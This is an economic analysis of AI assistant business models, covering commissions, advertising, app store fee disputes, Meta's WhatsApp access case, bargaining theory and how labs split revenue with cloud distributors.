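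Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market in which six sellers competed for a shopping agent's choice and a platform decided the order in which the agent saw their products. The platform could rank products by quality, by sellers' bids, or by a mixture of the two, and sellers could write manipulative descriptions. When the platform and the sellers both learned by trial and error what earned them the most, consumer surplus (the quality of the chosen product minus its price) fell by 37% compared with honest ranking and plain descriptions. When only the sellers learned and the platform kept ranking by quality, consumer surplus rose by 9.6%, because the better sellers could afford more persuasive descriptions.

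In a further test with fixed ranking rules, the sellers' tactics harmed consumers only when the platform ignored quality completely, so some payment for placement might do little damage. But the simulation assumes that the agent strongly favours products near the top of a list. Affonso based this assumption on tests of models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Without this bias most of the harm disappears, and newer models may be less biased.

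In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) studied a retail platform that earns commissions on two of three competing products, while an outside seller offers the third. The platform can provide an assistant that shortlists two products for the shopper to compare, or an agent that picks one for the shopper to approve. Either can choose among all three products. Their choices can raise prices as well as lower them. A mid-quality product may be shortlisted beside a better one for some shoppers and a cheaper one for others, but its seller has to charge everyone the same price. The seller may keep that price high and give up the thriftier shoppers.

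In this model the platform earns at least as much with the agent as with the shortlist, but it can earn less than without any AI, partly because it gets no commission when shoppers buy from the outside seller. Guo and colleagues leave out how the platform sets its commission, and they assume that the AI knows each shopper's preferences and always recommends accordingly. A real platform would be tempted to hide the outside product or rank it lower.

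Shoppers might pay for an assistant themselves if it saved them enough money, but sellers can respond by changing their prices. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which language models played the renters, the assistants and six rental firms. The firms advertised a low daily rate and made up the difference with a refuelling charge and a pre-ticked extra that renters had to cancel. Half the renters received assistants that could cancel the extra. These renters saved $13.70 per rental day while the firms' terms stayed fixed, and $8.70 once the firms could adjust them. Renters without assistants did not pay detectably more.

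Of the $8.70, $3.70 came from bookings that renters would otherwise have failed to complete, and the firms' new prices hardly affected that part. An assistant's owner could therefore find it easier to keep charging for finishing tasks than for avoiding hidden fees. But the simulated renters often failed to act on the small print they had read, and they read it on 82.5% of days, while studies of real shoppers find that at most 1% open it. The savings illustrate a mechanism and shouldn't be used to forecast what people would pay.

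### What assistants have charged so far

OpenAI first tried a commission, charging Shopify merchants 4% on sales completed inside ChatGPT, on top of Shopify's own fees, according to AI Central's *The New Middlemen*. Sinclair's *What OpenAI's 4% checkout fee means for the future of commerce* compares this with Amazon's referral fees of 8% to 15%. For a merchant with a $20 margin on a $100 sale, 4% is worth paying if it would otherwise lose at least a fifth of the sales. At Amazon's rates, that minimum rises to between 40% and 75%. OpenAI's lower fee is consistent with merchants still being able to do without its assistant.

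The commission didn't last in that form. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was scaling back Instant Checkout. Users compared products in ChatGPT but rarely bought them there, preferring shops where they already had accounts and saved cards. Purchases moved to the merchants' own sites. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November without a commission. AI Central reports that Google charged merchants nothing for sales through Gemini or AI Mode in spring 2026. Sinclair argues that Google can wait because its core business is already so profitable.

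Rochet and Tirole point out that an intermediary has trouble charging for transactions it can't observe, or that the two sides can complete without it. It may then charge for access or exposure instead, for example by selling ads. If a sale is worth an extra $14 to a merchant and one click in 50 leads to a sale, the merchant can pay up to 28 cents a click, wherever the shopper finally pays.

For now, OpenAI earns far more from users than from merchants. It launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, and on August 31 it reported that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). OpenAI would need $25 billion of purchases a year to earn as much from a 4% commission. Yet $1 billion is only about 83 cents a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. If its nearly 100 million subscribers paid an average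 of just $10 a month, an assumed figure, they would bring in nearly twelve times as much as advertising.

Microsoft has ads in Copilot, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see in its other apps. Google had also put ads in its AI products by March 2026, while Anthropic remained ad-free, according to *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found from companies' official documents that the ads they had introduced by May were generally cautious and clearly labelled. Microsoft, Perplexity and Meta had also added checkout or shopping features by then.

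Advertising can reduce users' trust in an assistant. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but people may doubt it or share less about themselves. In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants that Ji and colleagues cite, 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation once ads arrived. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* models the owner as choosing whether to show an ad each time a user asks a question. In the model, an ad earns money now, but repeated ads drive users to competitors and make them less likely to subscribe.

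Ji and colleagues modelled how an assistant with no competitors would combine ads and subscriptions. Ads make it profitable to offer a useful service to people who wouldn't pay for one, and some of these people gain. The middle plans, which carry some ads, get worse. This gives customers on the best ad-free plan a less attractive alternative, so the owner can charge them more for the same service. Consumers as a whole can do best under a moderate limit on ads, since a complete ban would remove the money that pays for the cheaper plans. The assumption of a single assistant matters because, in Armstrong's market, competition would return more of the advertising money to users, including those who pay.

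Merchants could also pay a lab without paying to influence its assistant. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant should not work as a merchant's "commission engine" and that brands should instead run separate sales agents whose commercial role is clear to customers. A lab could charge merchants for using its model to run these agents. The lab would earn less from its control over shoppers, but it would have less reason to distort its assistant's advice to them.

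For software, the eventual fee is still unclear because OpenAI opened its marketplace without announcing a revenue split. OpenAI may be holding fees down to attract developers, as the makers of operating systems have done. But developers who build for ChatGPT now risk hold-up if it sets high fees later. Rochet and Tirole describe a related problem with game consoles, where developers have to invest before the players arrive. A console maker that earns royalties on each game has a reason to keep the console cheap later, because it profits only if people buy a lot of games. If OpenAI promised a modest commission in advance, that might reassure developers more than having no stated fee.

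### How merchants resist

Some sellers refuse to deal with outside agents. Rinehart (2026) reports in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* that Amazon has repeatedly updated the file listing which automated visitors its site will accept, in order to bar AI agents, and that eBay's user agreement bans "buy-for-me agents". Shopify requires a person to review a purchase before such an agent completes it. Rinehart found in February that most retailers were not following eBay.

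Amazon is resisting other companies' assistants partly because it has advertising to protect and an assistant of its own that competes with them. An outside agent that bought from Amazon would still bring it a sale, but might bypass the ads and rankings that a human shopper sees. Amazon also sends its own shoppers to other sellers. Guo and colleagues report that its Shop Direct service includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that its Buy for Me agent can purchase tens of millions of them.

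In March 2026 a court order temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon, which raises the question of whether a seller may turn away an agent that the customer has authorised. Rinehart notes that under earlier American cases, such as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a platform can revoke access at will. He also describes a proposal by Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas to give users a right to send agents that identify themselves, act only on the user's instructions and take no more data than the purchase requires. Rinehart thinks it is too early for such a right, because agents can act much faster and in far greater numbers than human shoppers, and nobody yet understands the risks well.

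Zhang and Xu propose a compromise in which agents would have to meet set standards for security, user consent and record-keeping. A platform could not refuse an agent that met them merely because it was automated, but could still block one that did not. In their simulations, this worked better than giving either the platform or the user full control.

If sellers can refuse agents, an assistant's owner has to offer them terms they will accept. Even if users won a right to send agents, the owner could not automatically charge sellers. An agent that buys through an ordinary web page pays the listed price, and the seller has not agreed to pay a commission. The owner would still need an agreement, and its main threat would be to recommend other sellers, which would work best against little-known ones.

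Merchants have also backed protocols, or shared technical rules, for connecting shops to assistants. Google developed its Universal Commerce Protocol with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a separate one, which survived the retreat from Instant Checkout. In March 2026 Shopify began listing the products of every eligible shop in ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Mode and Copilot by default. AI Central reports that the shops keep their own checkouts and direct relationships with customers.

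Such protocols make it easier for a merchant to join every assistant, but this alone doesn't reduce what each assistant can charge. In Armstrong's model, merchants already join them all, and they pay high fees because each customer uses only one. Merchants benefit more from keeping the customer's details. A shopper who found a shop through ChatGPT can return to it directly next time, so the shop would lose fewer sales by leaving ChatGPT. Shopify could also bargain on behalf of millions of small shops whose individual threats to leave would mean little. But it might then charge them for this and replace the assistant as a powerful intermediary.

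Merchants could negotiate a low commission and still pay the assistant's owner in other ways. In *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling*, Ma (2026) simulated platforms with regulated commissions and found that they can sustain their revenue by changing which buyers and sellers they match. An assistant's owner could do the same by showing merchants to users more often if they buy its ads.

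## What do the app store fee disputes show?

Apple and Google control a route to customers through their app stores and charge sellers for using it, as the owner of a dominant AI assistant might one day do. For years the standard charge was 30% of each digital sale, such as a subscription or an extra costume in a game. In August 2020 Epic Games, which makes the game Fortnite, let players pay it directly at a 20% discount. Apple and Google removed the game from their stores, and Epic sued both. More than six years later the dispute with Apple continues, and the two cases have produced a lot of evidence about how a gatekeeper sets its fee and what leads it to charge less.

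### Apple's fee for leaving the App Store

Epic lost most of its case against Apple. In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California declined to find that Apple held an illegal monopoly. But she ordered Apple to drop its ban on steering, which means telling users inside an app that they can pay elsewhere and giving them a link.

Appeals delayed the change until January 2024. Apple then allowed the links but charged 12% to 27% on purchases users made after following one (MacRumors, *Apple Wants to Charge Developers Up to 15 Percent for Linking Outside*, 2026). A developer that takes its own payments must also pay a card processor. On a $100 purchase, a large developer might pay Apple $27 and the processor $3, for the same $30 total it would have paid using Apple's payment system.

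The same arithmetic would work for any gatekeeper. If selling inside the store costs 30% and taking payment outside costs 3%, a link fee of 27% or more removes any saving from taking payment outside. A court ruling that lets sellers do so therefore puts no pressure on the main commission unless it also limits the link fee.

On April 30, 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in "willful violation" of her order and barred it from charging anything on external payment links (MacRumors' *Epic Games Wins Major Victory as Apple is Ordered to Comply*, 2025). An appeals court agreed in December that Apple was in contempt, but held that it could collect a reasonable commission (MacRumors' *Apple Wins Ability to Charge Fees on External Payment Links*, 2025). Under the test that the trial judge now has to apply, the commission must reflect costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary for its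 coordination of external links" (quoted in Apple's Supreme Court brief, 2026).

The size of the fee depends heavily on which costs count. A link in someone else's app costs Apple very little, so a narrow reading would put the fee close to zero. Developing the iPhone's operating system and reviewing apps cost far more, but Apple would have to pay for both even if nobody followed a link.

On August 13, 2026, Apple proposed link fees of 15% for standard apps, 10% for subscription renewals and certain partner programmes, and 5% for developers in its Small Business Program, according to Subscription Insider's *Apple Proposes 15% Year-One Link-Out Fee, 10% on Subscription Renewals*. The court has not approved these rates. Apple also asked the court that day to send the two companies into settlement talks, according to Revera's *Apple Proposes New Commission on Out-of-App-Store Purchases in the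 US*. Apple lowered its proposed top fee to 15%, from 27% previously, under pressure from a judge rather than a competitor.

The proposed rates would save some developers much more than others. eWeek's *Apple Wants Up to 15% of External App Purchases* points out that a web checkout has its own costs. If these come to 3%, a small business that pays Apple 15% inside the App Store would pay 8% in total outside it. Apple also takes 15% of a subscription in its second year, but the total outside would be 13%. That would save the developer 20 cents on a $10 subscription, and a fixed card charge of 30 cents would more than cancel the saving.

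American developers currently pay Apple nothing on linked purchases, but Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) warns that this could change in 2027. The Supreme Court refused in August to pause the fee proceedings, and it will hear arguments about the contempt finding on January 11. Apple argues that a court can't hold a company in contempt for breaking the "spirit" of an order. If Apple wins, the cost test may also be thrown out, because Apple contends that it grew out of the contempt ruling. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) lists Spotify and Microsoft among Epic's other supporters.

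### Google's settlement and its withdrawal

Epic had more success against Google. In December 2023 a jury found that Google had broken antitrust law, even though Android phones, unlike iPhones, had always been able to run other app stores. Google had discouraged phone makers from promoting or preinstalling those stores, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026). In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival stores in its Play Store and share its catalogue of apps with them.

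Google appealed and lost, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement with Epic. The deal would have spared Google from carrying rival stores in the United States. In exchange, Google promised developers more freedom to distribute apps and take payments outside the Play Store. The two companies had also formed an $800 million business partnership (Siddiqui, 2026, *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*).

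Donato had appointed an economist, Nancy Rose of MIT, to assess the proposal. She thought it unlikely that rivals would "overcome their long-standing network-effect disadvantage in a timely manner" under its terms, since users go where the apps are and developers go where the users are. Google and Epic withdrew the settlement in July 2026, just before they were due to defend it in court. A gatekeeper and its strongest opponent can evidently reach a deal that suits them both and does little for anyone else. A large lab might similarly negotiate better terms with an app store for itself while smaller labs keep paying the standard rate.

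Google began admitting rival stores to the US Play Store on July 22 and charges each one $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews. Rival stores get Google's catalogue by default, but any developer can opt out, and the technology writer John Gruber guesses that the biggest ones will. In August, Judge Donato gave Google a week to remove extra taps and warning screens that made rival stores harder to install (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*). The injunction lasts three years, and Donato wants monthly reports on Google's compliance (Law360, *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*).

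Google kept the lower fees it had announced in March after the settlement ended. From June 30, 2026, it split its commission in two in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area (Feng, 2026, *Expanded billing choice and lower fees on Google Play*). Developers pay a service fee on every transaction, and a further 5% if they use Google's billing system. The service fee is 10% for subscriptions and for a developer's first $1 million of annual earnings. For most other purchases, Google lists a standard rate of 20% for users who installed the app after the change and 25% for users who already had it.

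### Apple's new terms in Europe

In the European Union, legislation rather than a lawsuit forced Apple to allow other app stores and outside payment. Apple responded with a complicated set of charges, including a fee for each installation of very popular apps, and spent two years arguing with the European Commission over them. On August 18, 2026, Apple announced a single set of terms, which took effect on October 1 (Apple, 2026). The Commission welcomed the new rates, according to *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* (Lovejoy, 2026).

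Apple's standard commission is 26% when the customer uses Apple's payment system, 20% when the developer uses another payment system inside the app, and 15% when the customer follows a link to a website. Apple charges 5% on apps from outside the App Store. For purchases through its own payment system, it charges 15% to small developers and on subscriptions after the first year, and it says this rate covers the vast majority of developers. A developer must keep its choice of payment options for 12 months, so it can't easily try a cheaper option and switch back.

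The table shows what a large developer would pay Apple or Google on a one-off digital purchase of $100, before any card processing costs of its own.

| Store | Customer pays through the store's system | Customer follows a link to the developer's website |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, United States | $30 | Nothing now; $15 under Apple's proposal |
| Apple, European Union | $26 | $15 |
| Google Play in the US, UK and EEA, newer installs | $25 | $20 |
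| Google Play in the US, UK and EEA, older installs | $30 | $20 |

The fees for paying through the store are still close to the old 30%, while the fees for paying outside it vary widely by jurisdiction. Google, which lost its case outright, has published a higher link fee than Apple is seeking. Google's loss mostly concerned its treatment of rival stores, and may cost it more than the fee table shows if those stores attract users.

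### What the commission pays for

Apple says that its European commissions reflect "the many ways Apple creates value for developers' apps", whichever payment system they use. Google justifies its service fee by the value of Android and the Play Store and by its continued investment in both. The economic argument for these fees is reasonable. Building an operating system, writing tools for developers and screening apps for malware are expensive, and most of the cost doesn't depend on the number of apps. Charging a percentage of sales is one way to cover that cost, and it lets developers join cheaply and pay more only if they succeed. Some of the money may also reach phone buyers through lower phone prices, as the two-sided pricing described earlier suggests.

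Epic argues that Apple and Google can charge so much because developers have no other way to reach phone users. Apple's treatment of physical goods supports this. An app that sells $100 shoes goes through the same review and uses many of the same tools as an app that sells a $100 game pass, but Apple takes no commission on the shoes. If the commission were simply a payment for tools and review, the shoe seller would owe something too, so Apple seems to charge commission where it is able to collect it.

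Under the companies' new price lists, payment processing makes up only a fifth to a quarter of the commission, and most of the rest is for access to customers. In Europe, a developer saves 6 points of Apple's 26% by using another payment system inside its app, another 5 by sending the customer to a website, and 10 more by leaving the App Store altogether. The remaining 5 points are for Apple's technology. Google charges 5 points of its 25% for billing. These differences don't measure costs, though, because a gatekeeper can set a small discount for a route it doesn't want developers to take.

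Security is a serious defence, even in a dispute about money. Apple still checks apps from outside its store for basic functions and serious threats, and its European terms stop apps from sending children under 13 to a website to pay. Parents would probably want some rule of this kind. But Google's warning screens for rival stores were also a security measure of a sort, and Donato treated them as obstacles to competition. A rule can protect both users and the gatekeeper's income, and it may be hard for an outsider to tell how much it does of each. The same difficulty arises when a shop blocks an AI agent and cites customer safety.

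The evidence suggests that a good part of the standard commission is economic rent. Apple and Google reduced their charges after courts and regulators intervened, and nothing suggests that their costs fell at the same time. This doesn't mean the right commission is zero, and the courts have not settled on a figure.

### Who kept the money when commissions fell

Lower app store fees could help pay for safety only if labs kept the savings. Labs might instead use them to lower prices.

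A game company that sells a costume at no cost per copy has no reason to change the price when the commission falls. If $20 brings in the most revenue, it is the best price whether the company keeps 70% or 85%. But each subscriber to an AI assistant adds computing costs, so a lower commission makes it profitable to serve people who would pay a bit less.

Suppose the most that different people would pay for a subscription ranges evenly from nothing to $40 a month, each subscriber costs $8 to serve, and the lab has no close competitors. If t is the commission, the lab's most profitable price is

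20 + 4 / (1 − t)

With a 30% commission, the lab charges $25.71 and has $10 left from each subscriber after paying the app store and the computing bill. With a 15% commission, it charges $24.71 and has $13 left. Users save $1 a month, and the lab gains $3 per subscriber and a few new subscribers. If labs competed with each other, they would probably pass more of the $3 on to users.

Developers seem to have kept most of their savings so far. In a 2025 study paid for by Apple, the economic consultancy Analysis Group looked at developers in Europe who had moved to an earlier set of alternative terms. Their commissions fell by about ten percentage points, but they kept prices the same or raised them for roughly nine products in ten. Apple had an interest in this result because it was arguing that Europe's rules did nothing for consumers. The study compared prices shortly before and after the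 switch, so it could have missed slower changes. But the finding is close to what theory predicts for products that cost almost nothing to copy.

Fortnite is a counterexample. When Epic offered direct payment in 2020, it passed on to players 20 points of the 30% it hoped to save. But Epic needed to give players a reason to use an unfamiliar payment system, and it was preparing a lawsuit in which a visible discount would help. A developer that wants to move customers to its own website may also have to share some of the saving to persuade them to switch.

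Neither case shows what developers did with the money they kept. Price data can't distinguish a company that hired more engineers from one that paid a dividend. The European evidence makes it plausible that a lab would keep much of the savings from a lower commission, at least for a while, but it doesn't show whether the lab would spend any of that money on safety.

### Meta's terms for rival chatbots on WhatsApp

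In a dispute over WhatsApp, AI assistants are the products that need a platform to reach users. Companies can talk to customers on WhatsApp through a paid service, and some AI firms used it to offer their assistants there. In 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed the terms so that firms could no longer use the service mainly to offer an assistant, though a shop could still run a chatbot to answer questions about orders. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the European Commission was concerned this would leave Meta's assistant as the only one on WhatsApp.

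Meta then offered to let its rivals back in for a fee. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors", but gave no details. On June 9, 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days while it completed its investigation. Meta said it would appeal. If Meta doesn't comply, it could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue.

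Even a small fee can exclude a free assistant. ChatGPT's advertising income works out to about 7 cents a month per weekly user. If WhatsApp charged a hypothetical one cent per reply, an assistant with the same advertising income per user would lose money on anyone who received more than seven replies a month. An assistant funded by subscriptions could afford a higher fee.

Meta also has a motive that an ordinary gatekeeper lacks, because it runs a competing assistant. A shopping mall that sets its rents too high loses tenants and income. If Meta sets its fee too high, rival assistants leave WhatsApp and some of their users may switch to Meta's assistant. Meta could therefore profit most from a fee so high that no rival pays it. Apple and Google are in a similar position when they set terms for assistants that compete with Siri and Gemini.

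Meta replied that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a product that many European businesses pay for. This is a fair point about OpenAI, which built an audience of more than a billion people without needing WhatsApp, but it is less convincing for a small firm whose assistant few people would look for by name. The Commission published its full decision in October, and MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises it. The decision rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified keeping them out, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

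The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first, and does not decide whether Meta broke the law. The Commission had not used this kind of emergency order since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026), and Ribera justified it by citing how fast AI markets are developing. If the case had taken as long as Epic's dispute with Apple, most people could have settled on an assistant before it was resolved.

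### How far assistants resemble app stores

The owner of a dominant assistant could copy Apple's link fee by letting merchants complete sales on their own sites, as OpenAI does now, and still charging a commission on sales to customers it sent. Merchants would then gain little from having their own checkout. But the owner would need to know which visits led to a sale. Apple can require developers to report linked purchases because it can remove their apps. An assistant's owner could threaten to recommend other sellers, but that is a weaker threat.

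The 30% app store rate is a poor guide to the commission assistant owners could charge on physical goods. A game company can give up 30% of a sale and still make money because another copy costs it almost nothing, but a shoe shop with a 20% margin would lose money. The shop also delivers the shoes itself, while a digital purchase is often worthless unless it works inside the app. App store rates are more relevant to software sold inside an assistant, such as the products in OpenAI's marketplace, where sellers have high margins and the assistant's owner can cut off access.

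Users are also less tied to an assistant than to a phone. An iPhone owner who wants to avoid Apple's commission may have to buy a different phone, while someone who dislikes ChatGPT can install Claude or Gemini on the phone they already have. This should make a very high fee harder to sustain if the fee raises prices or worsens the assistant's recommendations. This advantage for users will shrink if saved memories and connected accounts make assistants harder to leave.

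Agents might weaken the app stores too. Suppose a person asks an agent to subscribe to a music service, and the agent does this in a web browser on a cloud computer. Apple's proposed fee might not apply, because nobody followed a link inside an iPhone app. App stores could lose some of their commissions, and the assistant's owner would be well placed to ask for part of the saving. Apple would then have more reason to favour its own assistant or set stricter terms for the others.

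Labs therefore have mixed interests in how these cases end. They sell subscriptions, so they gain from any ruling that ties a gatekeeper's fee to its costs. But if they later become gatekeepers, merchants could use the same ruling against them.

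## How is revenue divided between a lab and its distributors?

App stores publish their commissions, and most developers have to accept them. Labs and distributors negotiate their largest deals privately, so the terms depend more on what each side could do without the other. Bargaining theory predicts how they will divide the money, and enough terms have leaked or appeared in company filings for a rough comparison with real deals.

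### Dividing the gain from one deal

Economists usually start from the solution in John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Each side gets what it would have earned without the deal (its outside option), plus a share of whatever the deal adds.

Suppose a lab's model would produce a total profit of 100 a year as the built-in assistant on a distributor's phones. Without the deal, the lab could earn 30 through its own app and website, and the distributor could earn 60 with its second-best model. They would earn 90 in total without the deal, so the deal adds 10. If they have equal bargaining power, each gets 5 more than it would earn alone, so the lab gets 35 and the distributor gets 65.

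If the second-best model were worth only 20, the lab and distributor would earn a combined 50 without a deal, and a deal would add another 50. The lab would get 30 plus half of that gain, or 55. It would earn 20 more than before with the same model and app because the distributor's alternative would be worth less.

Let V be the value of the deal, a the lab's outside option, b the distributor's outside option, and β the lab's share of the gain. The lab then receives

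a + β(V − a − b)

With equal power, β is one half and this becomes (V + a − b) / 2. Nash showed that the equal split follows from a few conditions, including that the two sides waste nothing and that sides in identical positions get the same amount. It also maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

Negotiating skill matters less when a model is easy to replace. If the lab won only a quarter of the gain, it would get 32.5 instead of 35 in the first example, but 42.5 instead of 55 in the second.

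Some economists think this method gives outside options too much weight. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) considers two sides that take turns making offers and lose something by waiting. In this model, a threat to walk away matters only if walking away would beat the ordinary split, which is 50 each out of 100 if neither side earns anything during the talks. A distributor with an alternative worth 60 must get 60, which leaves the lab 40. If the alternative is worth only 20, the distributor would not walk away from 50, so each side gets 50. The lab still does better when the distributor's alternative is poor, but the difference is 10 instead of 20 under the earlier method.

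### Several deals at once

Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and what it can get from one of them depends on its deals with the others. Horn and Wolinsky's *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger* (1988) introduced a common way to model this, in which each pair of firms strikes a Nash bargain while taking every other pair's deal as given. Economists call this Nash-in-Nash because the set of bargains is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair would want to change its deal if the others stayed the same.

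A hypothetical lab would earn 100 by selling through two clouds, 80 through either one alone, and 30 through its own website alone. Each cloud adds 20, because most of its customers would otherwise buy through the other. If the clouds have no alternative to the deal and bargaining power is equal, each cloud gets half of the 20 it adds, and the lab keeps 80. If the clouds negotiated as one firm, the lab's only alternative would be its website. The joint deal would add 70, the clouds would get half of that, and the lab would keep 65.

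This probably overstates the lab's share, because it assumes that when talks with one cloud fail, the other cloud's terms stay the same. The remaining cloud would more likely ask for a better deal. If both sides expect that, each cloud gets 15 and the lab keeps 70.

For the same reason, a distributor has more bargaining power when it can choose among several labs. If Apple lets users switch between ChatGPT and Claude inside Siri, losing either one does it little harm.

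### Investments that a partner can exploit

These examples take the value of a deal as given, but someone has to invest to create it. Suppose a lab could spend 20 adapting its model to one company's phone, which would raise the value of their deal by 30. The work would produce a net gain of 10. But if the two firms settle the price only after the lab has spent the money, the lab gets half of the extra 30, which is 15, and loses 5. A lab that expects this hold-up won't do the work.

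The firms could avoid the problem by agreeing on a price first or by sharing the cost. The lab could also choose improvements that it can use elsewhere. If the same spending also added 30 to the lab's own channel, its outside option would rise, and by the formula above the lab would gain the full 30. Labs that fear hold-up therefore have a reason to improve their models and their own apps, and to neglect work that is valuable only inside one distributor's product. That work could include safety checks, such as testing how an assistant handles a particular phone's permissions.

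### Payments between Apple, Google and OpenAI

Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for the Gemini-based technology behind Siri. Google pays Apple far more to be the default search engine in the iPhone's Safari browser. In his 2024 ruling in the US government's case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta put that payment at about $20 billion for 2022. A later ruling in the case restricts the terms of such deals.

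The two payments buy different things, so they don't show that a default is worth twenty times as much as a frontier model. In the Safari deal, Google is Apple's customer and gets searches on which it can sell ads. A witness at the trial disclosed that Apple received 36% of the revenue from those searches. In the Siri deal, Google is the supplier, and it gets no ads to sell and no users of its own.

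Bargaining theory gives a rough estimate of Gemini's value to Apple from the $1 billion payment. If supplying the models cost Google nothing and the two companies split the gain equally, Gemini would be worth about $2 billion a year more to Apple than the next-best option, or $2 per phone assuming roughly a billion iPhones. The actual advantage could be larger if Apple is the stronger negotiator, or if Google accepted a low price to keep another lab out of Siri. Apple and Google also negotiate over search, so either could make up for a poor price in one deal with a better price in the other.

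Apple's bargaining position could weaken. Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, argues that Apple risks relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Once Apple has fitted Siri closely to Gemini, replacing Gemini would take time and money, and Google could ask for more at renewal. The code that would let Claude appear inside Siri might help Apple, but adding a second assistant is much easier than replacing the models that run the first.

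When ChatGPT became available through Siri in 2024, Bloomberg reported that neither Apple nor OpenAI was paying the other. OpenAI would gain exposure and hoped to gain subscribers. It has since said in a court filing that the arrangement "dramatically underperformed", according to *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration* (Mendes, 2026). OpenAI had a reason to play down the deal's value, because Elon Musk's companies were suing it and Apple, alleging that they colluded to shut out competitors. Still, the claim is believable, because Siri passed only some requests to ChatGPT, which is a much weaker position than being the default, and people who wanted ChatGPT could open its app.

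If assistants start earning a lot from ads or merchants, labs may pay Apple for placement, as Google does in search. The default position would be worth bidding for if an assistant earned $20 a year from each iPhone user. Apple could instead keep its own assistant as the default, collect the $20 itself, and continue paying a lab a modest fee for the model.

### What the clouds keep from sales of Claude

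Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million for distribution in 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales through their clouds. Those sales came to about $2.16 billion, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue. The figures are from 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which summarises a Reuters report on a confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus.

Cloud marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic's outside option may not have worsened, because the other 52% came to nearly $8.5 billion in those six months, which gives it a large business of its own to fall back on. It is hard to know how many of the clouds' customers would switch to buying from Anthropic directly. Many companies prefer to buy from a cloud they already use,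 and Anthropic presents the reach it gets through the clouds as an advantage that no single organisation could easily build for itself.

The clouds' cut sounds much larger in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029*, which relays a report by The Information that roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through Amazon had gone to Amazon. Gross profit here means revenue minus the cost of running Claude on Amazon's servers. Both figures can be right. If a customer pays $100 and running the model costs $68, the gross profit is $32, so a $16 fee is 16% of revenue and half of gross profit.

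The Nash formula predicts an even split when the two sides have equal power and equally good outside options. If their deal ended, Anthropic could win back some of the customers directly or through another cloud, and Amazon could sell some of them a different model. But Amazon also profits from the computing that Anthropic buys from it, so it may well get more than half of what the two companies make together.

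The split also depends on whether the contract gives the distributor a share of revenue or a share of profit. Suppose the cost of running the model falls from $68 to $48 on each $100 sale. If Amazon takes 16% of revenue, Anthropic keeps the whole $20 saving. If the two split gross profit equally, Amazon's cut rises from $16 to $26 and Anthropic keeps half the saving. It is unclear from public reports which kind of contract the companies have. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic forecast that its payments to all its cloud partners would grow from about $360 million for 2025 to $1.9 billion for 2026 and $6.4 billion for 2027.

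### Why the published revenue figures disagree

In autumn 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at either $50 billion or $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that both figures came from the company. OpenAI's own accounting gives $50 billion. The company produced the $70 billion figure for investors who wanted a comparison with Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud partners differently.

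Under American accounting rules, a company that controls the product and is responsible for delivering it is the principal in a sale, and records the full price as revenue. A company that only helps someone else make the sale records its own cut. Anthropic treats itself as the principal when a cloud sells Claude, so it records the customer's whole bill. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in April 2026, OpenAI was recording 20 cents of each dollar that customers spent through a cloud partner.

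The table follows $100 that a customer spends through a cloud, using those reported shares.

| | Claude through Amazon or Google, 2025 | OpenAI models through Azure, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue the lab reports | $100 | $20 |
| Cloud's share | $16 | $80 |
| Lab's share | $84 | $20 |
| Who pays to run the model | Anthropic | Presumably Microsoft |

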